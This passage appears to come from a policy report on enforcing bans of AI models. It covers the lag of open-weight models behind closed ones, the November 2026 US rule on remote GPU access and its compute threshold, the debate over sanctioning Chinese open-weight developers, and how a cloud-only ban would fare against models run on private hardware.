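Normally, only the owner can observe a model running on a personal computer. If the computer is offline, there is no network traffic to record. The owner could avoid a check in a new graphics driver by keeping the old one. Epoch AI's totals cover the leading AI chips and include no figure for how much inference runs on gaming cards and laptops.

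### How far these models trail the best ones

Open-weight models, which can run outside the large clouds, are now only months behind closed models, so a regulator may not want to ignore the hardware there. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that a publicly available closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

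Epoch AI, using its own index, found a similar average lag of four months for the period since January 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the lag is not clearly shrinking.

Public tests may overstate how capable open models are, because developers can tune a model to do well on questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which would make a four-month gap closer to eight months. But this comparison is also flawed, because people who run private tests often use outside inference providers to keep their questions secret, and faulty set-ups at those providers can make an open model look worse than it is.

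These figures describe the best open models, which need at least a server. Models that fit on smaller hardware perform worse. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best model for a single server scored ten points below the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best model for a single GPU scored 23 points below. Neoteric compared the best closed model with the best single-GPU model on a test of fixing real software faults, and put the gap at roughly 10 percentage points in spring 2026, down from more than 25 a year before.

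Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a gaming card could run models as capable as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier, but cautioned that the real lag might be somewhat longer. There is no newer comparable estimate. If this one still holds, a government that banned a model for a dangerous ability could expect another model with similar general ability to run on a gaming PC about a year later. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecasts slower progress for the largest open models, with GLM 5.2-level ability fitting on one RTX 5090 in roughly 18 months.

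### Data centres abroad and chips from other countries

A customer can also rent chips in a country that doesn't enforce the ban. American companies design nearly all the AI chips in the world's data centres, as Feldgoise and colleagues point out, and buyers are installing more and more of them in Latin America, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. The local government can inspect those data centres, but the United States can mostly act only by having chip companies attach conditions to their sales.

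Epoch AI believes that most chips owned by Chinese companies are in China, though its estimates exclude smuggled chips. Chinese models increasingly run on Chinese chips there, although Feldgoise and colleagues write that China can't make enough advanced chips for its own companies, let alone for customers abroad. Checks built into Nvidia's products would not cover Chinese chips, and a probe on the power cable would work only if China let someone install it.

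For now, most users of Chinese models outside China depend on American hardware because China is short of chips. This gives the United States some influence over who can offer those models on a large scale, though it does not currently use its export rules for that purpose.

### What the November 2026 rule asks

Until recently, US export controls covered shipping a chip but not renting one out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in a third country.

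A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows that gap. BIS (2026) described its aim as preventing customers from getting around the limits on shipments through remote computing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, sets out how it works:

- A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to certain customers.
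- Those customers are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), in one data centre or in several that share work as a single system.
- The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has bought the chips.
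- Data centres that already served them above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

This control depends on who the customer is. A data centre that rents 1,000 H100s to a company based in Shanghai is above the threshold even if the company runs only American models. An American inference provider can serve a Chinese model from 5,000 H100s to users around the world without triggering the control, as long as the computing is not for a company on the restricted side. A data centre can check a customer's headquarters in company records, which is far easier than identifying the weights on a GPU.

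An earlier rule, from January 2026, follows the same approach. It sets conditions for licences to sell some advanced chips to China, and its Federal Register text requires buyers to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

The November rule also removes the US export classification that made certain AI model weights a controlled item in their own right. The Biden administration created that classification in January 2025 as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the system. A government that wanted to ban a particular model therefore could not build on that classification.

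The rule is already changing the market without any monitoring of workloads. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that sellers have told neoclouds they will not supply GPUs if any of the capacity goes to Chinese companies. Nvidia's own limit had been half of capacity. Since the rule took effect, thousands of Nvidia's B300 chips have gone up for resale, many of them meant for data centres serving Chinese firms.

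Sellers could in theory demand that neoclouds also refuse to host a banned model, but a neocloud couldn't promise that none of its customers would load one. It can promise not to sign contracts with Chinese companies because it can keep that promise by checking paperwork.

### How much inference fits under the threshold

TPP is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

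*12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s*

An H200 has more memory than an H100 but the same peak speed, so the number is the same.

| Hardware | TPP | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| One H200, as in the running example | 15,800 | 0.13% |
| One server with eight H200s | 126,400 | 1.05% |
| 95 such servers | 12,008,000 | 100% |

A data centre could provide a Chinese company with 94 eight-GPU servers without reaching the threshold, and each server could run its own copy of a model as large as Amazon Ergo. If each of the 752 GPUs instead served the 14-billion-parameter model to 32 users, the company could handle about 24,000 users at once. The rule would not require a licence for this, because its purpose is to limit access to large amounts of computing, especially for developing frontier models.

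The threshold is quite low for that purpose, at 760 H100s, or about 0.005% of the world's stock. Baker and colleagues set a higher threshold for their verification scheme, at thousands of leading chips used for several months. They, too, count chips in many locations as one cluster if a single organisation controls them.

They leave out small-scale use for two reasons. Covering it would mean intruding on modest computer clusters and even consumer hardware. It would also take more precise methods, since many of the proposed ones rely on sampling and approximation and could not tell a small violation from random error. They accept that this leaves a gap, because a frontier model may be dangerous even if it isn't deployed on a large scale.

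Lowering the threshold would not close the gap. A limit of 100,000 TPP would cover a single eight-GPU server, but it would also bring in thousands of small businesses and research groups and still miss gaming PCs. As chips get faster, a fixed threshold aimed at large clusters now could eventually apply to ordinary machines.

### The warning about Chinese models

One official US statement did mention models. On 13 May 2025, BIS warned of possible consequences if companies allowed American AI chips to be used "for training and inference of Chinese AI models", in the words of a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Read literally, that wording would cover an American inference provider serving a DeepSeek model.

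The legal threat was narrower than the warning. Companies risked penalties if they carried out specified activities without permission and an export violation occurred. Foreign companies also risked being added to the Entity List, a register of organisations that others need a licence to supply with controlled American goods. BIS gave the example of training models that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for companies based in China or other listed countries. This example again depends on the customer and the purpose, and concerns training more than inference.

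It is unclear whether BIS still stands by the warning. Morrison Foerster does not list withdrawal of the warning among the main changes in the November rule. The warning has not stopped American companies from serving Chinese models. Amazon and several American inference providers do so openly, and Feldgoise and colleagues note that Nvidia publishes resources to help companies run them on its chips.

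### The dispute over banning open-weight models

In 2025, the US Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI companies to the Entity List, which would in effect have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. In July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could impose sanctions on Chinese developers of open-weight frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's models.

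Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed a blanket ban. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to restrict exports of powerful chips, prevent distillation on an industrial scale and require safety tests for all sufficiently powerful models, open or closed. Both companies have a commercial interest in the policy. Anthropic competes with developers of open models and would benefit from limits on distillation. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on.

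In September, Mozilla, which supports open models, wrote that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". So the US currently has no ban on any open-weight model to enforce at run time.

The measures under discussion would have affected companies more than the copies people had already downloaded. Sanctions on Moonshot could make Amazon or a neocloud stop offering Kimi K3, because a large company has a lot to lose, but they would not remove the weights from computers that already had them. Amodei's proposals have the same limit once a model is public. A safety test can prevent a release, but if testers discover a dangerous ability afterwards, the government still has to look for copies.

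### What a ban in the large clouds would change

A ban enforced only by large clouds and inference providers would still make a banned model much less convenient to use. In a developer survey that Mozilla published with the research firm SlashData, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. High infrastructure or computing costs were a challenge for 27% of respondents, and 23% cited the difficulty of deploying, hosting or scaling a model. If running an open model on one's own hardware puts off many lawful users, who have no reason to hide, removing a banned model from every public catalogue would probably end most casual use of it.

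It would also make large deployments harder. Running 10,000 copies of an AI agent at once on the 14-billion-parameter model, each with a 10,000-token conversation, would take 313 H200 GPUs at 32 agents per GPU. A cloud provider might not recognise the model, but it would know that one customer was renting 313 GPUs and could ask what they were for.

The same fleet could run on gaming cards. With the model at four bits per weight, an RTX 5090 has about 25 gigabytes left for the cache, enough for 15 of these conversations. The owner would need 667 cards, which would cost about $1.7 million at the 2025 price. They would also need computers to hold the cards and several hundred kilowatts of power. That might be too expensive for a criminal gang but not for a government or a well-funded company.

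Larger models are easier to keep off private hardware. A single copy of Amazon Ergo quantized to four bits would need at least 18 gaming graphics cards, and the slow connections between them would slow it down. Running many agents that capable would require purpose-built servers, which come from a few manufacturers and are harder to buy unnoticed.

Such a ban would drive the people a regulator most wants to find off the cloud. Someone who uses a banned model to plan a crime needs only one copy and can already run it at home, and would have a strong reason to do so if cloud companies began to scan for it. Investigators would then lose the billing records and network traffic the cloud company might have given them, and would have to rely on informants or on seizing the computer. Nobody has measured how many users would move, because nobody has tried to enforce such a ban.

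A ban's reach also depends on whether the model's weights were ever public. Baker and colleagues describe a scheme in which the developer keeps every copy of a model encrypted and only chips with built-in checks can decrypt it. If this worked, a stolen file would be useless on a gaming PC. The scheme would have to be in place before any unencrypted copy got out, so it could protect a closed frontier model but not one whose weights are already public, such as Kimi K3.
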